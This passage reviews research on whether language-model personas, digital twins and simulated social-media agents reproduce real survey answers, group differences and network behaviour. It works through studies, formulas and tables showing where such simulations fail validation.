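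The interviews helped much less with predicting behaviour. In five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, agents given both interviews and survey data had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Assigning everyone the average choice would have given an error of 0.28, and agents given only demographic facts had an error of 0.27. The participants' own choices differed by 0.21 between sessions.

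### When only the average is right

Survey researchers often need only the figures for the whole sample, not predictions for individuals. The average is the easiest of these figures to get right. In the invented example below, six people and six synthetic respondents with the same party and age rate a proposed parking charge from 0 to 100.

| Respondent | Real rating | Synthetic rating |
|---|---|---|
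| Democrat, 30 | 20 | 70 |
| Democrat, 45 | 95 | 65 |
| Democrat, 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Republican, 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Republican, 45 | 45 | 35 |
| Republican, 60 | 80 | 30 |
| **Average** | **50** | **50** |
| Standard deviation | 30 | 16 |
| Democrats' average minus Republicans' | 10 | 30 |
| Correlation with age | 0.68 | −0.26 |

The synthetic respondents' answers match those of real people on average, but they vary about half as much, differ three times as much between parties, and change with age in the opposite direction. A campaign that used the synthetic answers to decide whom to persuade would target older Republicans, who already like the charge in the real data.

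Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, found some of these errors in real data. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt demographic and political personas and rate its feelings toward social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, but the answers varied too little. Regression estimates of how background relates to opinion also often differed from the human ones. Small changes in wording altered the results. The same prompt also gave different results over a three-month period, presumably because the company had changed the model. Both problems make such studies harder to replicate.

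Models much newer than ChatGPT 3.5 make the same errors. The table shows four of the eight distortions Park and colleagues measured with Claude Opus 5.5.

| Measure | Demographic facts only | Interview and survey data | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
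| Typical size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The third row shows that agents caricature partisans in survey answers as well as in posts. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in a typical attitude that ideology accounts for, which is about 7 percent for real people (0.26) and 32 percent for agents (0.57). Real conservatives hold many opinions that don't fit the label, while agents given little more than the label hold far fewer. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) also reports that synthetic answers are too coherent and too narrow in range.

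Richer data reduced seven of the eight distortions, all except a tendency to play the economic games too rationally, but eliminated none. The median reduction across all eight was 53.5 percent. Training an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' own responses along with their interviews and survey data raised the median reduction to 69 percent, while training it with demographic facts alone gave 28 percent.

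A newer model isn't necessarily better at matching real people's answers. Park and colleagues note that GPT-4o, given only demographic facts, had shown little of the narrowing seen in Opus 5.5.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from data about one particular person, so the agents built from interviews are digital twins too. The *Science News* article *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) described a new study in which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were based on. That study is almost certainly *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in the journal *Science Advances*.

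Peng and colleagues started with people who had already answered 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. To create a "digital twin" of each person, they put all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into GPT-4.1's prompt. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and sharing news. In all, 1,784 people took part, according to the news release in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

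The researchers measured accuracy by how far a twin's answer $t$ was from the person's answer $h$:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|h-t|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

Accuracy here is 1 minus the gap between a person's answer and the answer of their "twin", a language-model persona meant to respond as they would, divided by the range of the scale. If a man chooses 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and his twin chooses 4, the accuracy is $1 - 2/6 \approx 0.67$. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, and personas given only 14 demographic facts did about as well as the twins. On an earlier set of tasks, people who answered twice matched their own first answers with an accuracy of 0.817.

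The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged just 0.197, but on this measure the twins did do better than the demographic personas. Correlation can rise a lot while accuracy barely changes. For one outcome, about feeling a lack of control, personas given only demographic facts had an accuracy of 0.892 and a correlation of 0.105, while those given the full data had an accuracy of 0.907 and a correlation of 0.555. When most people give similar answers, a persona can be accurate by guessing the usual answer for everybody, but predicting who will be above or below it requires knowledge of the individual.

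A correlation of 0.2 is low but has some value. Peng and colleagues estimate that a standard machine-learning model would need results from about 180 participants in the actual study to match it, whereas the twins reached it without any of those results.

The twins did poorly at matching the sample as a whole. Their average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, roughly the error we would expect from asking only eight to ten people. Running more twins wouldn't reduce this error, since they would share the same bias. The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

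### Why two studies of twins seem to disagree

Park and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.78 for Big Five scores in their first version, almost four times the figure in Peng and colleagues' mega-study. Much of the difference arises because Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for one outcome at a time, while Park and colleagues calculated them across answers for one person at a time.

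The second kind of correlation is much easier to get. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so an agent that gives everyone the same typical profile will correlate well with most of them. This probably explains why, in the revised paper, agents given only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' Big Five scores, even though their average error was the same as if they had given everyone the sample average (0.65 points on a five-point scale). With interviews and survey data, the error fell to 0.47. The participants' own scores differed by 0.30 between sessions.

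The questions differed too. Many GSS questions cover subjects that came up in the interviews, such as work, religion and race. The mega-study included new experiments on topics that the 500 questions may have barely covered. Its twins did better on social and personality measures than on politics.

Still, the two teams agree on the main weakness of simple personas. Park and colleagues repeated one of Peng's tests, which compares an agent with the same model given no information about anybody. Agents given demographic facts agreed with this generic respondent 75 percent of the time and with their own person only 61 percent of the time. Agents given a two-hour interview and survey data agreed more with their own person (73 percent) than with the generic respondent (64 percent). These results seem a fair reason to distrust personas with five or six attributes, at least as stand-ins for individuals.

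### Do the answers get group differences right?

Many users of synthetic surveys care less about individuals than about differences of opinion between groups, such as women and men or people at different income levels. The evidence on these differences is less favourable, and studies conflict on the direction of the error.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested digital twins against high-quality opinion polls. It concludes that they estimate public opinion poorly and that their errors are especially large for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

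The two faults in that chapter can easily occur together. If nearly every synthetic member of a group gives the group's most typical answer, a view held by 65 percent of real members can be held by 95 percent of synthetic ones. This can also widen a modest gap between two groups.

But *Necessary for What?* (2026), which used real panelists' demographic records, found that models make groups look more alike than they are. The models kept differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religious affiliation and ethnic origin. For example, a model's answers might correctly show that two groups differ in income but wrongly give them the same opinion of the police.

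*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared answers from three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The surveys covered seven topics, from health to crime, and the groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models shrank group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified correctly which groups differed most. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question, so switching models would change the error but not necessarily reduce it.

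The most damaging result is that the models' group-specific answers were less accurate than simply giving every group the survey's average answer. It is surprisingly easy for this to happen. Take two groups of equal size, with a real gap of $g$ between their averages, and suppose that a model gets the overall average right but produces a gap of $s$. Each group's estimate is then off by $|s-g|/2$. If we ignore the groups and give both the overall average, each estimate is off by $|g|/2$. With $g$ positive, the model does better only when

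$$0 < s < 2g$$

In the parking example, the real gap between the parties was 10 points and the synthetic gap was 30. The synthetic answers correctly show that Democrats like the charge more, but their average for each party is off by 10 points. Guessing the overall average for both parties would be off by only 5.

The inequality also shows that shrinking a gap can't by itself produce Ratto's result, because predicting a gap that is too small but in the right direction is still more accurate than predicting no gap. The models must also have reversed some differences, more than doubled others, or misjudged the overall level of opinion. The last possibility matters because the models were at somewhat of a disadvantage. They were compared with a survey average from real respondents, which someone who wants to avoid running a survey doesn't have. But the comparison is the right one for someone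 who has that average and wants a breakdown by group, and it suggests not asking a model for one.

A European system did better on the same kind of comparison. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another category for two distributions to match:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |p_x - q_x|$$

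where $p_x$ and $q_x$ are the real and simulated shares choosing answer $x$. On questions held back from training, the system's error was 0.0449, compared with 0.0556 for the national figure and 0.0509 for a statistical model based on demographics. It also got the direction of group differences right 84.3 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, given a few examples, were only slightly behind on direction, at 82.9 and 80.9 percent.

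These results don't contradict Ratto's as much as they seem to. The held-back questions came from families of surveys that the system had seen in training, so it had learned how Europeans answer similar questions. On entirely new questions, its error was 0.0468, higher than the two Claude models' 0.0369 and 0.0331. The improvement over the national figure is real, but it amounts to about one answer in a hundred.

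*Plausible but Not Valid* tested steerability one demographic field at a time and found that every field affected the models' answers, even where the human data showed no matching difference. Adding a field to make a persona more realistic is therefore likely to change the answers, whether or not it should.

Errors can be very large for small groups. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a synthetic sample missed Donald Trump's approval rating by about four points. Its estimates of opinion among Hispanic and Black respondents were off by roughly 15 points on average, and errors for small subgroups reached 30 points. Verasight has an interest in the outcome because it sells surveys of real people, but the pattern agrees with the Pew report.

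### Repeatable and still wrong

*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, who tested whether companies can treat getting the same result twice from a synthetic survey as a sign of quality. They repeated a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves, with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and three samples of real people.

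Repeatability depended heavily on how the respondents were generated. When a single prompt produced a whole batch of respondents, the results passed an average of 59 percent of consistency checks between survey waves. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75 percent. The best procedure, which first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 86 percent, compared with 87 percent for the human samples.

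Average agreement with the human answers was below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, however repeatable the synthetic answers were. The most elaborate procedure mostly made the models' answers about the market more repeatable and hardly brought them closer to the human answers.

The example also shows why checking stability is tempting. A company can do it in an afternoon without surveying anyone, whereas checking realism requires the human survey the company hoped to avoid.

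### Detail that a model wrote

The twin studies used interviews and questionnaires from real people. For many other personas, a language model supplies the detail, for example by turning a few survey answers into a character with an occupation and hobbies. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues found that the more of a persona the model had written, the further the simulated answers moved from real opinion, and simulated votes in the 2024 American presidential election shifted toward the Democrats.

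This fits what we know about twins. A real interview contains facts that the model couldn't have guessed, such as a lifelong union member's dislike of his union. Invented detail adds no such facts, so it makes the persona longer but no more like a particular person. It may even make the persona less like that person, because every invented hobby or opinion can push the next answer in the same direction.

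### How accurate do the answers need to be?

Defenders of simulation accept most of these faults. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis et al., 2025) argues that researchers can already use synthetic respondents for pilot studies and for generating hypotheses, because later studies with real participants will test the results. The paper also predicts that richer data about individuals will improve the simulations, and the revised results with interviews support this.

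Whether personas can replace people in a pilot study depends on the pilot's purpose. A simulation that gets the order of effects right may be enough to find confusing questions or choose the most promising of several experiments. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on participants and agents. Effect sizes among participants correlated at 0.92 with those among the agents that had interviews and survey data. This result is encouraging, but five experiments provide only limited evidence.

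Pilots also help researchers decide how many participants they need, and for that purpose these agents would be dangerous. They exaggerated effects by a median factor of 4.9. To detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, a common rule of thumb is to recruit

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people per group. A true effect of 0.4 requires about 100. If the agents show an effect 4.9 times as large, 1.96, the formula gives about 4. Because the effect is squared, the planned study would be 24 times too small and would most likely find nothing.

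Using agents to generate hypotheses has a similar problem. In one of the five experiments, the participants showed practically no effect ($d = 0.04$), but agents given demographic facts showed a clear one ($d = 0.23$), so a researcher using them would have pursued a false lead. Agents given interviews, with or without the survey data, matched the participants' result. A false lead does much less harm than a false conclusion, as long as somebody runs the human study.

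People act on election forecasts without any such second stage. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic polls with same-day polling averages in 14 races. The synthetic polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points (root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses), and the polling averages missed it by 6.4. Verasight again has an interest here, and 14 races are few, but at least no model could have learned the November 2026 results in training.

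Collecting richer data also weakens the argument that personas are cheaper than surveying people. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 for 1,052 people. For a single survey, asking them the questions directly would be cheaper and more accurate. The expense makes sense only if researchers reuse the agents for many later questions. Gallup, another American polling organisation, is exploring this with agents built from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. It is comparing the agents' answers with those of real panel members and plans to consider wider uses only if the evidence supports them.

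Other organisations could do the same with surveys they have already run. *Necessary for What?* outlines such an audit, which separately checks whether demographic records improve predictions of individual answers, overall distributions and comparisons between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) offers a public benchmark that compares models with simple statistical methods fitted to human data. Users most often leave out this comparison with a simple method, and in several of these studies it showed that a seemingly impressive score was ordinary. A model that does well on old questions may still do badly on new ones. In the test that missed Trump's approval rating by about four points, Verasight also asked about the party vote and included a new question about housing and zoning. Only the overall figures for approval and the party vote were tolerably accurate,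 although people would most want a synthetic survey to answer new questions.

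## Do groups of persona agents behave like real social networks?

An agent's error can spread through a simulated network, whereas a synthetic respondent's wrong answer affects only one row of a survey. For example, if an agent is a little too hostile to the other party and never reposts that party's supporters, it then never follows them. Their later posts rarely reach its feed, and its own posts go mainly to people who already agree with it. A group of agents can therefore behave less realistically than its members do individually, or more realistically if their errors happen to cancel.

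Simulations reproduce some well-known features of real networks. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) lists several, including homophily (people connect mostly with people like themselves), the friendship paradox (on average, people's friends have more friends than they do) and scale-free structure (a few accounts have a very large number of connections, while most have very few).

Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, compared simulated friendships with eight real friendship networks, including those of physicians, students and prisoners. They described 50 personas by gender, age, race, religion and political party, then had a model act as one persona at a time and choose friends from the list. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best of the six models, producing networks about as dense, clustered and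 well connected as the real ones. When the model could also see the friendships formed so far, a few personas became very popular, as happens in real networks. Having the model generate the whole network at once worked much worse.

But several of these features are easy to produce. The friendship paradox follows from arithmetic in any network of mutual friendships where some people have more friends than others. If newcomers prefer to follow popular accounts, a few accounts will gain enormous followings, even without a language model. Reproducing such features rules out a badly broken simulation, but it doesn't show that agents choose friends or answer each other as people do.

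### Comparisons with two real platforms

Composta and colleagues simulated the 2022 Italian election with 100 agents over 21 simulated days. They ran the simulation ten times for each combination of two models, two starting networks and two feeds. The agents wrote coherent posts and formed connections. The researchers describe the resulting network as realistic, but they compared the simulation with Twitter only on who replied to whom and how toxic the replies were.

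The study calculated the share of each political group's replies that went to supporters of the same group, then correlated the four shares with the real ones. With the smaller Llama model, the median correlation was 0.85 for the standard feed and 0.6 for a feed of random posts. About 91 percent of these correlations were not statistically significant, but that was almost inevitable because a correlation between four pairs of numbers has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test.

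A more serious problem is that some of the agreement came from the setup. The sizes of the groups were taken from the Twitter data, and the Right was the largest. Even if agents had replied at random, supporters of the Right would have sent the largest share of their replies to their own side. Replies between different groups are harder to match by chance, and their median correlations were only 0.17 to 0.4.

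Toxicity in the simulation matched Twitter poorly, even though the models were uncensored and each agent had a toxicity level taken from a real user. About 97 to 98 percent of the correlations were not significant. Hostility within groups was fairly even across the four groups on Twitter but not in the simulation. The agents' tone was also generally more neutral and less varied than people's.

Composta and colleagues had no human data on how opinions changed, so they compared their agents with a standard mathematical model in which people move toward their contacts' opinions but partly hold on to their initial ones. Opinions mostly drifted toward neutrality in both simulations, though they changed in sudden jumps among the agents and gradually in the mathematical model. Agreement between two simulations is only slight evidence about Italian voters. Composta and colleagues attribute the weak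 matches partly to the short runs, and consider such simulations far from ready for quantitative prediction.

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) made a more thorough comparison in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*. They simulated the technology forum of Voat, a Reddit-like site, with agents running on an uncensored 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral. They compared 30 simulation runs of 30 days each with 30 separate 30-day periods of the real forum. Using many real periods shows how much the forum varies from month to month, which a single comparison can't.

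| Measure | Simulation | Real forum |
|---|---|---|
| Users in 30 days | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Threads started by the most active 1% of users | 5% | 30% |
| Connections held by the best-connected 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Clustering (how often a user's contacts also talk to each other) | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Users in the densely connected core | 20% | 5% |
| Mean toxicity of opening posts (0 to 1) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
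| Mean toxicity of comments (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The simulation matches Voat well in the first two rows, but Tomašević and colleagues had set the population's growth, turnover and activity using other periods of the same forum, so the match mainly shows that the settings worked. The simulation differed more from Voat in things they didn't set. A handful of very active users dominated the real forum, and the simulation had nobody like them, probably in part because each agent could take at most ten actions whenever it became active. Agents also had no memory of each other, which may explain why repeated exchanges between the same two users were rarer than on Voat.

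The agents were only moderately more toxic than real users on average, but much of their toxicity appeared in opening posts, which were fairly hostile. Real users tended to open threads politely and argue in the comments.

Of the simulated topics, 99.6 percent had a counterpart on Voat. However, the setup favored a match, since the agents' interests all came from a list of technology subjects and the links they shared came from the forum itself. The score also didn't measure how many of Voat's topics appeared in the simulation. A typical run had 24 topics and the sample of real threads had 140, so many real topics could be missing without lowering the score.

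The researchers invented the personas rather than matching them to Voat's users. All were right of centre, in proportions chosen to approximate the site's politics. In a shorter test, replacing them with neutral personas cut average toxicity by 47 percent, so the persona has a large effect on a forum's tone.

### Predicting the effect of a change to the feed

Many researchers simulate social networks to find out what would happen if a platform changed its rules. Such a simulation could still be useful if it got the everyday level of activity wrong, as long as it predicted the effect of the change.

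*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. The study's 13,835 agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each persona contained little more than a name, age, gender and level of education. In each of 20 rounds, an agent saw 40 real tweets and could like, repost or comment on them, or follow their authors. The researchers added two or four news posts to some feeds. In other feeds, they added two and either moved them to the top or displayed them as posts by celebrities.

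| Feed | News engagements per agent per round |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.03 |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 |
| Two added, shown as posts by celebrities | 0.35 |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 |
| Two added, near the top of the feed | 1.62 |

Li and colleagues could check only the added posts against human behaviour, using an experiment that had increased the share of news in people's YouTube recommendations. They divided the rise in the news share of what people watched by the rise in the news share of what YouTube showed them, and did the same for the agents' engagement:

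$$\frac{16.29}{11.99} \approx 1.36 \ \text{(people)}, \qquad \frac{6.55}{4.93} \approx 1.33 \ \text{(two posts)}, \qquad \frac{10.98}{9.86} \approx 1.11 \ \text{(four posts)}$$

The agreement is close for two posts, but the measure is easy to do well on. An agent that liked tweets at random would score about 1, because news would make up the same share of its likes as of its feed. The result for four posts is closer to this random score than to the human result. The human experiment also involved watching videos, which is quite different from liking or reposting tweets.

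The most striking prediction is that posts near the top of a feed get about seven times as much engagement as the same posts in random positions, but this has not been checked against human data. In unchanged feeds, the first three of the 40 posts received 70 percent of all engagement. People also favour the top of a feed, but they do so because they lose interest as they scroll, while the model receives the whole feed as one long text and may give more weight to its beginning. Li and colleagues warn against taking the size of this effect literally.

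They also report that the interventions worked about equally well across ages, genders and levels of education. This may be because the interventions are robust, or because the personas barely affected the results. The largest difference between levels of education was about 21 percent, while even the weakest intervention increased engagement more than eightfold. The simulation also wasn't much like a real social network, because the agents' feeds came from a fixed pool of tweets and lacked the feedback of a real platform.

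*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* repeated a famous Facebook experiment on 61 million people, using about 20,000 agents running on GPT-4.1 models. A reminder to vote that named contacts who planned to vote increased simulated turnout by 5.6 percent, and a plain reminder increased it by 1.2 percent. On Facebook, only the reminder naming friends had a measurable effect, so the simulation ranked the two reminders correctly, but its effects were larger than the real ones. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that inflated effects are common in such work. The models may also have read about the Facebook experiment in training, which would make the correct ranking weaker evidence that the agents behave like people.

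### Which sentences in the persona divide the network?

Michailidis and colleagues tested how personas affect a network by removing parts of the persona while keeping the platform fixed. They gave 500 agents personas based on ANES respondents and ran each version ten times with different random seeds, for 5,000 steps per run. At each step an agent saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. After reposting, it decided whether to follow the author.

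The main results are for GPT-4o mini. The researchers report consistent results with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, though they ran GPT-5.4-mini with only 200 agents and 2,000 steps because of its cost.

They removed three kinds of sentence from the personas, one after another: those about loving or hating politicians and groups, the one naming the agent's party ("You are a strong Democrat"), and the one about its past vote. After all three were removed, an agent still had a political outlook because its persona kept sentences such as "You consider yourself slightly liberal" and its list of the country's most important problems.

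To measure ties between the parties, Michailidis and colleagues used the E-I index, which compares external links, between agents of different parties ($EL$), with internal links, within a party ($IL$):

$$EI = \frac{EL - IL}{EL + IL}$$

The index is −1 if nobody follows anyone from the other party and +1 if everybody follows only the other party. For comparison, they used a study of about 4,000 US state legislators on Twitter, which found that 21.5 percent of connections crossed party lines. Out of 1,000 such connections, 215 would be external and 785 internal, so

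$$EI = \frac{215 - 785}{1000} = -0.57$$

The table shows how the agents changed as more sentences disappeared. Each row also includes the removals above it.

| Removed from the persona | Gap between ratings of own and other party | Ties across parties |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 15 points larger than in the survey | Almost none |
| Love and hate statements | Matches the survey | Still almost none |
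| Party identity | Smaller than in the survey | Republicans close to 21.5% |
| Past vote | Smaller still | Democrats close to 21.5% as well |

No version matched every benchmark, so a researcher who checked only one could choose a version that fails another. The second version does best on the party ratings, but its network is still almost completely divided. The third and fourth do better on the network, but their agents feel less strongly about the parties than the real respondents did.

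Other answers depended on other parts of the persona. With the full persona, every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. Removing the love and hate statements did not change these descriptions, but removing the party name did. Much as with personality questionnaires, an answer seems to depend most on the persona sentence that resembles the question, which would explain why the love and hate statements mainly affected the thermometer ratings.

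After all three removals, 46 percent of Democratic agents and 22 percent of Republican agents were willing to follow someone from the other party. In a study of Twitter users during the 2012 election, 33 percent of liberals followed conservatives and 20 percent of conservatives followed liberals. The simulation seems to reproduce conservatives' greater reluctance to follow the other side, but this may be another false match, because an experiment on Twitter found that both sides preferred their own party about equally.

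The benchmarks are not ideal. Legislators have professional reasons to follow colleagues, and the 2012 study included only people who followed politicians. Those people are probably more partisan than ordinary users, so the near absence of cross-party ties among the agents looks even less realistic.

Removing the same sentences only from the public biographies had little effect. An agent sees another agent's biography only after reposting that agent, so if its private persona stops it from reposting opponents, it never sees their biographies.

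### Why does party outweigh everything else?

Michailidis and colleagues attribute the political division to the salience problem, in which a persona turns each survey answer into an instruction that is always active, even if the respondent rarely thinks about the subject. They tested this with the soccer sentences, which told half of the agents that they loved soccer and half that they hated it. The network stayed just as divided by politics after this second strong preference was added, which suggests that the political sentences were not powerful only because the persona contained little else. When the researchers removed political sentences, agents separated more by their feelings about soccer, but the increase was uneven and soon levelled off well below the political division.

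The second result fits the idea that any sentence in a persona can become an instruction. But if being always present were all that mattered, soccer should have divided the agents about as much as party did. Models evidently treat politics as a better reason than sport for choosing whom to follow. (The agents were also sharing news, which may have given them few occasions to disagree about soccer.)

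The friendship networks support this view. Chang and colleagues described each persona with five short attributes, including a party label, but no love or hate statements or past votes. Party still dominated the personas' choice of friends. GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned it in 87 percent of its reasons for choosing a friend, compared with 43 percent for religion and 12 percent for race. When the researchers shuffled the attributes so that party was unrelated to the others, the personas still divided mainly by party.

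Chang and colleagues measured the division by dividing the share of ties that crossed party lines by the share expected if people ignored party:

$$H = \frac{C_{\text{obs}}}{C_{\text{exp}}}$$

$H$ has an advantage over the E-I index, which depends on group sizes. If 90 percent of users were Democrats and everyone chose contacts at random, only 18 percent of ties would cross party lines. The E-I index would be −0.64, which looks like strong segregation, but $H$ would be 1.

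In a study of real Twitter users, cross-party ties were 47 percent rarer than expected ($H$ = 0.53). In networks generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, they were 66 percent rarer when the model was given the existing friendships and 82 percent rarer when it wasn't. The networks from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B had no cross-party ties and split into two separate parts. But the models seemed to underestimate how much people choose friends of their own race and religion, so they didn't exaggerate every preference for similar friends.

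Adding interests did not help, partly because the model had invented them. It gave "social justice" as an interest to 62.5 percent of the Democrats and 0.2 percent of the Republicans, so the interests revealed the party. The soccer sentences didn't have this problem because they were divided evenly between the parties, but they didn't help either.

Salience is therefore probably only part of the explanation. Another part may be that models learn from online text, in which people constantly argue about party and seldom mention their friends in the other party. To separate the two, researchers could give agents identical political views, tell some that they discuss politics every day and others that they hardly ever think about it, and see whether the second group forms more cross-party ties. If it does, recording how much respondents care about politics would improve the personas; otherwise,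 better survey questions won't solve the problem.

### Layout, feed size and the mix of personalities

Choices that look trivial can also change the outcome. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Every persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise points, and the only difference was whether the description was laid out as prose or as a bullet list.

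The effect of a persona's layout on cooperation varied by model, so testing only one model can mislead. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when their persona was a bullet list than when it was a paragraph. The difference was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Some of this may be specific to the game. If one player defects early, the other is likely to retaliate, so a slight change in the first move can lead to larger differences over ten rounds. But layout also mattered against an opponent that always cooperated. Agents with their persona in a table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with theirs in a paragraph, which is the most a player can gain by defecting against that opponent. Changing the layout alone therefore took agents from almost always cooperating to almost always defecting.

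None of these personas had a party or a Big Five trait, so we can't infer from the 76-point figure how much persona layout would change a simulated Twitter. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed views on AI regulation, but they varied the platform rather than the layout of the personas. Agents shown ten posts instead of five interacted somewhat more with others who shared their view. Changing how much the agents remembered, or how often they became active, had no significant effect.

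The mix of personalities in a group also affects polarization. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, ran 991 simulations of 100 agents each, with six models and six contested topics, and varied both the average level of each Big Five trait and how much agents differed in it. Groups with varied personalities held a wider range of opinions but were less divided into separate camps. In groups with similar personalities, agents mostly agreed with each other and had little contact with any who disagreed. The varied groups were therefore more polarized when measured by range of opinions, but less polarized when measured by contact between camps.

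Openness increased polarization in groups of disagreeable agents and reduced it in groups of agreeable ones. This could explain why studies of single traits contradict each other. It also means that a simulation using only "average" or only extreme personalities may get the direction of an effect wrong.

In one condition, Bin Tareaf based the distribution of traits on published norms for real populations. This makes the mix of agents more realistic, but not necessarily their behavior. Bin Tareaf used a questionnaire to check that each model had adopted its traits, and acknowledges that models that pass it may not keep those traits through a long interaction.

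### Are the platforms or the personas to blame?

Larooij and Törnberg simulated 500 agents, also based on ANES respondents, that could only post, repost and follow. After 10,000 steps, about 8 percent of ties crossed party lines (an average E-I index of −0.84). The top 10 percent of users had 75 to 80 percent of all followers, and more partisan users were slightly more popular.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the platform, in stronger forms than a real company would be likely to accept. Showing posts from strangers chronologically instead of by popularity spread attention much more evenly but made extreme users relatively more influential. Promoting posts by political opponents changed little. Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning improved cross-party ties the most, raising the index to −0.74, a change of about 13 percent. They suggest that the problems may lie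 in the basic architecture of social media, where partisan reposting determines who becomes visible and therefore who gains followers.

The persona experiment considerably weakens this conclusion. It used a version of the same platform, and Törnberg is an author of both papers. Deleting a few sentences from the personas raised cross-party ties from almost none to nearly the level among legislators, a bigger change than any of the six interventions produced. The mechanism may still be real, since partisan reposting would also divide a network of people. But its strength in the simulation depends on how partisan the reposting is, which comes largely from the personas.

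The failed interventions also become hard to interpret. If agents would almost never repost opponents, showing them more posts by opponents can't achieve much, but it might work on people who are lukewarm about the other party. Repeating the six interventions with less partisan personas would show whether they fail because of the platform or because of the agents.

Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with a small Llama model and DeepSeek-R1, so the patterns are not peculiar to GPT-4o mini. But all three models used the same personas, which could have caused the same error in each.

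Their result on unequal attention is less vulnerable to this problem, because popular posts can attract more reposts regardless of the agents' political views. But not every simulation produces a realistic degree of inequality. On the simulated Voat forum, activity and connections were far less concentrated than on the real one. Larooij and Törnberg call their findings a starting point and describe validation as a persistent challenge.

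### What validation would have to include

Simulations are appearing much faster than methods for checking them. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 already returned 4,200 results for that year. It describes the lack of validation as "heavily under-addressed".

Ye and colleagues accept fairly light tests when researchers use a simulation only to suggest a hypothesis, but ask for more when researchers use it to explain why something happens, and the most when they use it to recommend a policy. This is sensible, though even a light test should include a second model and a second layout of the persona, since both are easy to try.

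Michailidis and colleagues add that researchers should vary whatever they want to draw conclusions about. To support a claim about platforms, they should compare different platforms using the same personas. They should then repeat the comparison with different personas, since the first set may have caused the result.

Comparisons with human data need outcomes that the designers didn't set themselves. As with synthetic surveys, they should also include a simple baseline. Agents that reply at random would have shown how much of the Italian result came from the sizes of the political groups. In the news experiment, the baseline is a score of 1, which is what agents get if they like posts at random.

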